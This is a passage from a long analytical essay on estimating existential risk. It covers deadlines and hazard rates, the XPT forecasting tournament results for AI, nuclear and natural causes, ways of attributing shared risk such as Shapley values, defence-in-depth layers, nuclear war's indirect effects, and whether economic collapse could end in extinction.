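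The example also counts only the first trigger. If the trigger could recur, with a 10% chance of extinction each time, the fast cause would still be more likely to cause extinction by 2100 (2.2% against 1.4%). But the slow cause would be more likely to do so by any deadline from 2139 onwards. A long lag reduces the risk of extinction before a near deadline, but not the long-run risk.

Finally, something else could kill everyone during the lag. The slow cause would then be like the poison whose victim is beheaded before it takes effect. If the risk from all other causes were 20% per century, the chance of this happening within 45 years would be about 10%, which would lower the slow cause's scores for completed extinctions by about a tenth.

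### Risk per century and risk over the whole future

Over very long periods, a hazard rate and a cumulative probability differ enormously. Nick Bostrom has argued that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction sounds tiny only because Bostrom means cumulative risk over ten million centuries.

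To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a constant risk r per century such that

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 0.00000001

which makes r slightly less than two in a million. Several well-known estimates put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. If the risk would otherwise stay that high, Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction would require making every century about 100,000 times safer. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century or the next, but have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

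This criticism depends on the risk staying high. Some writers, including Ord, think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a permanently low level. If they are right, humanity will probably have a very long future if it survives the next century or two, and a small cut in this century's risk raises the chance of that future by almost as much. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. The disagreement is therefore largely about how high the risk will be in the distant future, which no evidence we have now can settle.

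Thorstad's argument about *background risk*, meaning the risk from everything other than the cause in question, bears directly on how far a cause brings extinction forward. Suppose the total risk is r per century, and somebody permanently removes a cause that contributes d. The expected future then grows by

d / (r(r − d)) centuries.

If a cause contributes one percentage point to a total extinction risk of 20% per century, removing it extends humanity's survival by only 26 years on average, because something else will probably end humanity soon anyway. If the total risk is 2% per century, removing the same cause adds 5,000 years. A deadline of 2100 can make the two cases look almost identical.

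A time limit can have a large effect on cost estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie studied a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its original level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost becomes $7,100 to $20,000 if the total risk is 20% per century, but hardly changes if the total risk is 1%.

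### One tournament, three deadlines

Participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimated several extinction risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives the medians, which come from superforecasters except in the second row.

| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
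| Natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear weapons reverses between the 2030 and 2050 deadlines. For 2030, they thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction, and natural disasters four times as likely as AI. For 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons, and for 2100 about five times. A lag may explain part of the change, but the forecasters' written arguments suggest the simpler explanation that many doubted sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time.

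The ranking also depends on the outcome being forecast. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe at all three dates. They estimated the nuclear risk at 50 times the AI risk for 2030 (0.5% against 0.01%), but less than twice the AI risk for 2100 (4% against 2.13%).

These numbers are a warning against converting a forecast for 2100 into a constant yearly rate. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI works out at about 0.005% a year. Over the eight years from the tournament to the end of 2030, that would make nearly 0.04%, or almost 400 times what they actually forecast. The medians instead imply a hazard rate that rises sharply, from roughly 0.00001% a year before 2030 to 0.0015% in the following two decades and 0.007% in the second half of the century. The experts' medians imply a different pattern, with a peak of about 0.05% a year between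 2030 and 2050 and a slight fall afterwards. (This is only approximate, because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.)

The two groups disagreed less about distant deadlines than about near ones. The experts' figure for AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. In the follow-up survey that assumed AGI by 2070, moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median, from 1% to 3%, but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Apparently the experts expected that if AGI killed everyone, it would do so fairly quickly, while the superforecasters thought the danger would take longer to develop.

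### Sceptics who worry about later centuries

The 2023 project with sceptical and worried forecasters gives more detail about this difference in timing. Eleven people from each side spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the end, the worried group gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

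The institute also asked the participants to split their thousand-year forecasts by period. Those forecasts covered extinction and other bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
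| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the worried group placed most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. But the periods differ greatly in length. The sceptics' medians come to about 10 percentage points per century before 2100, 12 in the next century, and only 2.4 per century after that. So the sceptics also thought the next two centuries would be unusually dangerous.

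The institute changed both the outcome and the deadline. Broadening the outcome while keeping the deadline at 2100 reduced the ratio between the groups' answers from more than 160 to one to less than five to one, but widened the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the deadline to 3023 then narrowed the gap to ten points. These figures do not show that both groups expected similar chances of *extinction* over a thousand years, because many of the outcomes counted would leave billions of people alive.

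Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the worried group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Some sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people for a long time, or that AI's physical abilities would develop much more slowly than its cognitive ones. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

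### How far ahead can forecasters see?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved by the time of its review. AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Green technology had advanced more slowly than the forecasters expected. They predicted that machines would remove hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

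Overall, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming that nothing will change is useless for forecasting extinction, because it rules extinction out from the start. The median of many forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than assuming the current trend would continue.

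The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. A forecaster's good record on questions about 2024 therefore gives us very little reason to trust their estimate for 2100 over anyone else's.

Karger and colleagues noticed that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when a forecast is less likely to embarrass them. That may be right, but people who sincerely expected a late disaster would give the same pattern of forecasts. The worried group also overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be, which fits the psychological explanation better.

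An error about the pace of AI would change the XPT's forecasts proportionally more for earlier deadlines than for later ones. Suppose the superforecasters were right about everything except speed, and each stage of the danger will come ten years earlier than they thought. The risk they assigned to 2040 would then apply to 2030, and so on. If we assume a constant hazard rate between their dates, and after 2100, their forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 would rise about 150-fold, from 0.0001% to 0.015%. The forecast for 2050 would more than triple, from 0.03% to 0.1%, and the forecast for 2100 would rise by less than a fifth, from 0.38% to 0.45%.

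## How much of the risk belongs to each cause when several act together?

Suppose the risk of human extinction this century is 3%. In some of the possible histories that make up this 3%, war alone kills everyone. In others, an engineered pathogen kills everyone in peacetime. In the rest, a war leads to the release of a pathogen, as in the invented history, and neither alone would have caused extinction. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing war needs to know how much of the 3% comes from war, which depends on how it counts the histories that involve both.

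### Risks and risk factors

Toby Ord divides the total risk in two ways, by existential risks and by risk factors. He uses "existential risk" for a threat that could destroy humanity's long-term potential by itself, such as an asteroid. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a *risk factor* as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. The opposite, a *security factor*, reduces that probability.

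In the podcast interview 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord measures a risk factor by imagining a button that eliminates it:

contribution of F = P(catastrophe with F as it is) − P(catastrophe with F removed)

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and guesses that it would fall by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, if there were no chance of a war between great powers. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. So a diplomat who eases tension between the United States and China may be working on a larger share of existential risk than an astronomer who tracks asteroids, even if such a war would almost certainly leave survivors.

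A risk factor can also get worse. Suppose the total risk is 15% without any threat of great-power war, 16.7% today, and 25% (an invented figure) in a world permanently on the brink of one. The threat of war adds 1.7 points now, but would add 10 at its highest level. Someone who considers only the 1.7 points will underrate work that keeps the threat from growing.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* doubts that the distinction means much. If war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning of a pandemic also makes it more likely that there has been a war, because both statements say that

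P(war and pandemic) > P(war) × P(pandemic)

This is true, but it only shows that probabilities have no direction. War could still cause pandemics without pandemics causing war. One reader replied that whether something is labelled a risk or a risk factor depends on what a person is trying to change. Someone who works on pandemics treats great-power war as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. That seems right, so we shouldn't expect a single correct list of risks and another of risk factors.

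### Should we stop dividing the risk by cause?

Rafael Harth argues in *Existential Risk is a single category* that definitions of existential risk describe outcomes without mentioning their causes. In his example, which is very close to the invented history, nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilization, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. Harth thinks the question of whether this belongs under nuclear weapons or bioterrorism is neither well defined nor important, and that we should ask only how much each factor adds to the total risk.

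In a discussion of the essay, Harth supposed that climate change adds 10 points to existential risk, 1 point directly through heat and 9 by creating tensions that lead to nuclear war. Anyone who asked only about the direct effect would undervalue a solution to climate change by a factor of ten. Harth accepted that the 10 points depend on the rest of the world staying as it is. If the risk of nuclear war were eliminated first, solving climate change would reduce existential risk by only 1 point.

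One reader objected that science works by isolating factors and that direct effects are much easier to reason about. The reader also doubted that anyone can look more than 50 years ahead without ignoring some of a factor's effects. Harth replied that researchers using his approach can still isolate a factor, but must consider all of its effects. The objection is a good reason to distrust estimates of indirect effects, but leaving those effects out treats them as zero, which is often the least plausible value.

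Another reader worried about losing a useful distinction between the few technologies that might be able to end civilization outright and the many things, such as bad government, that merely make society worse. If contributing to the risk is enough to count as a cause, nearly everything counts. Ord has a similar concern about his own concept of risk factors. Better education, for example, probably lowers existential risk, so people could use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to do, and neglect dangers that hardly anyone else is working on.

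Considering how much each factor contributes resolves part of this worry, since most factors add very little. But for decisions about money or careers, the important question is how much a particular project would change the total risk, which may have little to do with the size of the factor. Education, for example, might be a very large factor, but millions of people already work on it, so one more teacher would barely change the risk.

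### Three ways to divide 3%

Suppose the 3% consists of

- 0.5 points from histories that need only a war,
- 1 point from histories that need only a pathogen, and
- 1.5 points from histories that need both.

Preventing all wars would reduce the risk of extinction by 2 points, and preventing all releases of pathogens would reduce it by 2.5 points. These add up to 4.5 points, although the total risk is 3, because each reduction includes the 1.5 points from cases in which extinction requires both a war and a release.

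Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the *attributable fraction*, the share of cases of a disease that would disappear if a given cause did. In this example the attributable fractions are 67% for war and 83% for pathogens, which add up to 150%. Phenylketonuria is an extreme case. People with this inherited disorder cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is in most foods that contain protein, and on an ordinary diet it damages their brains. A special diet largely prevents the damage, so nearly 100% of it is attributable to genes and nearly 100% to diet.

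If either cause would have been enough on its own, as with the twin wars, the sum is too low instead, because removing only one would not prevent extinction.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up. We introduce the causes one at a time, note how much each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order. Write v for the risk in a world that contains only the causes named in brackets. The *Shapley value* of war is

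½ × [v(war) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(war and pathogen) − v(pathogen)]

= ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 1.25 points

The same calculation gives the pathogen 1.75 points. With only two causes, this simply splits the shared 1.5 points in half.

The shares depend on which causes we list. Suppose that in the histories where extinction requires both a war and a pathogen, it also requires a world that depends on traded food. If we list this dependence as a cause, we split the shared points three ways. War's share falls from 1.25 points to 1, the pathogen's falls to 1.5, and dependence on trade gets 0.5. The danger is unchanged, and preventing war would still lower the risk by 2 points.

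| Rule | War | Pathogen | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove this cause and leave the other | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | How much would preventing this cause save? |
| Count only histories that don't need the other cause | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | How much would preventing this cause save if the other were already gone? |
| Shapley value | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 | How can we share out the total without counting anything twice? |
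| Count the first event, assuming the war comes first | 2 | 1 | 3 | How will the path to extinction begin? |
| Count the last deliberate act, assuming someone chose to release the pathogen | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Whom would a criminal court probably hold responsible? |

A funder should normally start with the first row, and move towards the second if other people are about to eliminate the other cause. The overlap matters much less for small projects. Cutting the risk of war by 10% saves 0.2 points, and cutting the risk of a release by 10% saves 0.25. Doing both saves 0.435 points, almost the sum of 0.45, if each cut reduces the shared part in proportion.

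The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, for dividing credit. Without it, if one organisation had ended war and another had made pathogens harmless, their claims could add up to 4.5 percentage points of risk removed, although the total was only 3. A forecaster estimating whether anyone will be alive in 2101 can ignore the shares and use the 3% total.

*A critique of The Precipice* examines Ord's rule that the world should ideally spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. The critique objects that Ord offers no proof, and that some risks look far more tractable than others from the start. For instance, biologists understand pandemics fairly well, while nobody has a precise account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.

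The rule is also ambiguous when causes overlap. War would get 44% of the money according to the first row of the table, 33% according to the second and 42% according to the third. A planner can avoid choosing between the rows by comparing how much total risk each project would remove per dollar.

### Multiplying along a path and adding across paths

To estimate the shared part, we need the probability of each step given that all the earlier steps have happened. For a path from war (W) through a collapse of trade (C) and the release of a pathogen (R) to extinction (E),

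P(path) = P(W) × P(C | W) × P(R | W and C) × P(E | W and C and R)

If the four probabilities along one path are 30%, 50%, 20% and 50%, their product is 1.5%. These four figures are invented and probably far too high. The probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the distinct paths.

An easy mistake at the third step is to use the probability of a release in normal times. This ignores that the war makes a release more likely, which is what makes the pathway dangerous. If the probability in normal times is 2%, the product falls to 0.15%, a tenth of the right answer.

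The paths also must not overlap, so a war that leads to a pathogen can be counted only once. And the sum leaves out any path that nobody has thought of. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but as Ord points out, nobody suggested nuclear winter until the early 1980s. So for almost four decades, every list of paths from nuclear war to extinction was missing what is now the best-known one.

Ord is sceptical of many stories about double catastrophes. If two unrelated disasters each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. For the combination to matter, one disaster must make the other much more likely or much more deadly.

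The effect of an indirect cause also depends on the size of the risk it raises, so a small increase in a large risk can matter more than a tenfold increase in a small one. In the interview, Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century. A one in 20 chance of a disaster that made this risk ten times higher would add 0.0045 percentage points to the total. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, so a strain on governments that raised it by a tenth would add 0.33 percentage points, about 74 times as much.

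poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, applied this kind of arithmetic to wars between the United States, China, India and Russia. The model starts with a chance of about 35% that some of these countries will fight a serious, direct war by 2100. It then follows several paths, some in which the war destroys civilization directly and some in which it leaves survivors exposed to a later disaster. On the nuclear path, for example, the essay cites an estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, then lowers it to about 5% because the underlying research is controversial. Altogether, the risk of an existential catastrophe due to great-power war by 2100 comes to between 1% and 2%. Dividing by 35% gives a chance of roughly 3% to 6% that a serious war would end in such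 a catastrophe.

This figure is close to Ord's 1.7 points, but it measures something different. Ord's button would remove the threat of war, and he expects much of the benefit to come from better cooperation and fewer new weapons. poppinfresh left the effects of international tension out of the model because they could raise or lower the risk. Tension makes treaties harder to reach, but it can also speed up work on defences, and governments that distrust each other are less likely to all adopt the same bad policy. poppinfresh also expects some of the probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research, so the agreement between the two figures is only weak evidence that either is right.

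### Three layers of defence

A different way to divide a path is by the chances people have to stop it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops it from becoming global. *Resilience* means that some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

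p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so that p is 1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, but cutting five percentage points lowers p to 0.75% if they come from c, 0.9% if they come from g and 0.5% if they come from e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three we can halve most often for the money. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, and deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies make more sense. For most other risks, the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out, so a large budget should cover all three.

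This rule accounts only for extinction. Halving c would also halve the number of catastrophes that stop short of extinction, while halving e would help only after a global catastrophe had happened. Anyone who also cares about the smaller catastrophes has a reason to spend more on prevention.

The three layers help explain how a regional war could raise the risk of extinction so much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat such a war as a risk factor because it makes countries less willing to cooperate, which weakens many defences at once. Suppose a pathogen has a 1% chance of getting past prevention, a 20% chance of then spreading worldwide and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, so that p, the chance of extinction, is 0.01%. If a war doubles all three probabilities, p becomes eight times as high. Raising each by just a tenth of its value raises p by about a third.

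Their example of a smaller disaster with this structure is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had caused so many planes to be diverted there that the usual separate routes for taxiing and takeoff were unavailable. The attack didn't directly hurt anyone on the two planes, but it removed the precaution that would have kept them apart.

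Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify each risk separately for each layer, so they don't need to choose a single cause. In one of their examples, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear war, civilization never recovers, and the survivors are killed by another catastrophe that an advanced civilization could easily have avoided. They classify the origin as a conflict and the ending as the loss of a crucial ability. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out interactions between layers and between risks. During a pandemic, for instance, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

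### When the causes produce each other

All these calculations begin with a list of separate causes. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, argue that such lists have made researchers confuse a risk with a *hazard*, the event or process that starts the damage. They say risk comes from hazards acting on a vulnerable world, and that the same economy and politics produce both the hazards and the vulnerability. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that we face "global catastrophic risk – not risks".

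They describe three contributions to risk besides hazards. *Vulnerability* determines how much damage a hazard does. *Amplification* makes that damage grow, as when one ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and disrupted billions of dollars of trade. *Latent risk* stays dormant until the world changes. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a later war that stopped the spraying could cause very fast warming.

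Connections between countries can reduce small risks while increasing large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Similarly, trade lets a country survive a local crop failure by importing food, but it also lets a big enough failure spread everywhere.

Some of these processes are feedback loops. A bad harvest raises food prices, governments respond by restricting exports, and the restrictions raise prices further. We can't attribute 60% of the resulting hunger to the harvest and 40% to the restrictions, because the bad harvest led to most of the restrictions and would have done much less harm without them.

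But we can still ask what would happen if either one were removed. If better crops would have prevented all of the hunger and a treaty against export bans would have prevented most of it, both are worth considering, even though their effects add up to more than 100%. The systems view is a strong objection to dividing a risk into separate shares, but a much weaker objection to comparing policies. Nobody can trace all of the connections, though, so an estimate of what a policy would prevent may be badly wrong.

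Arnscheidt and colleagues also warn that talking about systems can hide who is responsible. They cite a finding that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide emissions people have caused, and note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of humanity, so the argument that connections make such a catastrophe worse doesn't show that they make extinction much more likely, especially since the last survivors would probably be the people who depended on those connections least.

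### Nuclear war, directly and indirectly

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord splits the risk from nuclear weapons into two probabilities. He gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's potential, for a combined risk of one in 1,000. The second probability is low because the scientists who now study nuclear winter don't see how it could kill everyone, although the astronomer Carl Sagan thought it could. People in New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, for example, might survive because those places have mild coastal climates and plenty of fish. Most of Ord's 2% comes from the possibility that nuclear war would have an effect nobody has thought of yet. Ord made these estimates around 2020 and has since written that, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the nuclear situation is markedly worse than anyone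 expected then, which affects the first probability more than the second.

Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, thinks the direct danger is smaller still. Asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, he said the chance of their doing so "alone and directly" was far enough below 0.1% that he judged nuclear projects mainly by the deaths and disruption they would prevent. One forecaster used data on past wars and models of famine to estimate a risk of about six in a trillion per year, some 600,000 times lower than the median superforecaster's estimate up to 2050. A critic replied that no model of something so poorly understood can justify such a small number. If there is even a 10% chance that a better model would put the risk at 0.001% a year, the average risk is at least 0.0001% a year.

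Yet Shulman also argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear war comes from its indirect effects. A war between the major powers might lead a government to release a secret arsenal of biological weapons while hospitals and laboratories were in ruins. It would damage international cooperation. It could also affect which governments were still powerful when advanced AI arrived, and so make a permanent worldwide dictatorship more likely. The biological weapons could cause extinction, but a dictatorship would count only as an existential catastrophe.

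Indirect effects don't have to be large to add more risk than direct ones. By Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war has a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe by itself. If it also raised the risk from everything else by 2 percentage points, or roughly an eighth of the total risk of about 17%, the indirect risk would equal the direct risk. If the direct risk is ten times smaller, as Shulman might say, an increase of 0.2 points would match it.

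Showing that the increase would happen is much harder. The forecaster who had calculated the very low direct risk asked Shulman for evidence that a nuclear war would lead to the release of biological weapons, and doubted that it would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely. Others agreed that an event on this scale could make the long-term future better or worse. For example, a war that destroyed advanced computer chip factories might delay dangerous technologies as well as useful ones. Shulman's view seems more likely than not to be right, because a nuclear war would damage so many defences at once, but it rests on an argument about mechanisms rather than on measurement.

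If he is right, projects that address nuclear war could have similar benefits for people alive today but very different effects on extinction risk. Preventing the war would remove both the direct and the indirect danger. Storing food for neutral countries could save hundreds of millions of people from famine but would do little to stop the surviving powers from using their other weapons.

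## Could economic collapse end in human extinction?

In the invented history, trade breaks down after the war and before the famine. An economic collapse could also be the trigger, beginning with a banking crisis or a wave of defaults without a war. Anyone who argues that such a collapse could end in extinction has to show how it would lead to war, hunger or a general failure of society, and the evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

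People use "economic collapse" for very different conditions. In a *depression*, output and employment stay low for years, but farms, power stations and governments keep working. US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and the world's population kept growing. In a *breakdown of trade and finance*, countries can no longer pay each other or import much, so many of them run short of fuel, fertiliser, spare parts and food. In a *civilizational collapse*, the basic systems fail. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* applies the term only when nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and effective government produce little or nothing, all at once, for more than six months.

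No depression has come close to causing human extinction. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect money to lose its value and international trade to stop if 40% of people die or stop working, but Rodriguez could not find a written source for the figure.

### From a downturn to a war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but wars also make countries poor, so the correlation alone doesn't show that poverty causes war. In 2004 the economists Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to separate the two effects with data on 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Rain affects farm incomes and wars don't affect rain, so they used changes in rainfall to isolate changes in economic growth that conflict could not have caused. When growth fell by five percentage points, the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year rose by about half.

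Later work weakened this result. Antonio Ciccone showed in 2011 that it came from unusually high rainfall two years before a conflict, not from drought just before one. In newer data, he found no relationship between rainfall and conflict. In 2014, Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman instead studied changes in the world prices of goods that developing countries export. Falling prices did not make new conflicts more likely, even when the fall was large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. Downturns may therefore be more likely to prolong wars than to start them.

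The 2008 financial crisis was a larger test of the idea. World trade shrank by about 12% in 2009, but no major powers went to war over it, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that international institutions kept trade open and prevented a repeat of the 1930s. The political effects may have been slower. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis (from 10% to 13%, for example), but not after an ordinary recession. A crisis might bring a government to power that starts a war years later. Germany in the 1930s is the obvious example, but it is only one case, and Germany had other grievances.

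None of this is strong evidence about extinction. Datasets of civil conflict commonly include any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and the causes of a small rebellion may have little to do with the causes of a nuclear war. The 2008 crisis was also much milder than the collapse people worry about. An ordinary recession does not seem to make a great-power war likely, but nobody has good data on the effects of a far deeper one.

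### From a trade breakdown to a famine

Hanson (2007) explains in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* why a small shock can do disproportionate damage. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and many other specialised systems, and a long failure of any one can bring down the rest. Trust can fail in a similar way. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one if his life is at stake. Thieves then expect to get away with theft, and other people stop investing in anything a thief could take.

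Arrangements that save money in normal times can make this worse. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies, each supplying ten cities, and chose how much spare capacity to keep. Some could move surplus power between cities. In computer simulations, their companies were 35 times as likely as the others to suffer a blackout in all ten cities at once.

The best evidence on food comes from models of what would happen if industry stopped. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021) estimated that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 10–30% in the first year, and by 34–43% once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and other supplies. Industrialised regions would lose the most, while Africa, where many farmers already use few of these supplies, would lose less.

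By a rough calculation, the worst of these figures, a 43% loss, would leave enough food for about six billion of 8.5 billion people. Rodriguez estimates that the world would have about 20% more calories than it needed if every country that eats more than 2,100 calories per person per day rationed itself to that level. If we treat that surplus as a fifth of today's supply, the food left after a 43% loss would feed about 71% of humanity. The shortfall, food for nearly 2.5 billion people, would cause by far the worst famine in history. It could be smaller if people ate the grain that they now feed to animals, or larger if food could not reach the people who needed it. Even so, a famine of this size would not come close to killing everyone.

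It is also doubtful that a financial collapse would do this much damage to farming. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, considered large-scale damage to the electrical grid from solar storms, nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, pandemics or cyberattacks. After a banking crisis, the fertiliser factories and tractors would still be there, and a government could seize them, ration fuel and print new money. Anyone who claims that a financial collapse would cause the modelled famine has to explain why nearly every government would fail to take such steps before its stocks ran out.

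The same caution applies to models of trade. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) found that many countries could lose 50–100% of their food imports, but in a scenario where something like a nuclear war had blocked the sunlight. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) sees a serious chance of an abrupt and unprecedented food shock this century. Its examples of causes include war, volcanoes, pandemics and AI, but not a financial crisis.

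*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a much worse scenario than economic collapse, in which all farming stops but infrastructure is undamaged. Even then, the United States might keep most of its industry running without trade because its economy is diversified, and its large food reserves would give it time to produce alternative foods. Both the total loss and the intact infrastructure are deliberately unrealistic, but intact infrastructure is the right assumption for a purely financial collapse.

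### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of a collapse of civilization would die out within about a generation, and considered three catastrophes of increasing severity, each starting from a population of eight billion.

| Share of humanity killed at the start | Still alive | Other damage | Rodriguez's guess at how many survive the aftermath | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
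| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Several tens of millions or more | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling, possibly a lingering pathogen | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are personal judgements, some based on an hour or two of research. The text at one point calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case, but a reader identified this as a slip because it contradicts the rest of the study. Another reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–10% and thought that was too high for the second case, since 800 million people is about the world's population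 in 1750.

The survivors would have a *grace period* in which they could live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores while they learned to farm or fish. Its length depends mainly on how many people share the supplies. Rodriguez estimated that the stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year, but hundreds of millions for perhaps a decade. For 800,000 people there would be enough for at least 50 years, so the limit would be how long the food keeps. An interview a year later, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), recorded a much shorter estimate for billions of people, of days or at most a couple of weeks. Stocks also vary with the season, and one reader calculated that they would be about half as large just before the northern harvest as at the end of the year.

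A purely economic collapse would begin with everyone alive, so it would have the shortest grace period. Twice as many people as in Rodriguez's first case would be competing for the same food. One reader worried that if a population far too large for its food supply shared it equally, everyone would starve, and that desperate hunters might wipe out the animals that a smaller population could have lived on. Another pointed out that without transport, food would be eaten close to where it was produced. This would be terrible for people in cities, but would make it more likely that somebody survived.

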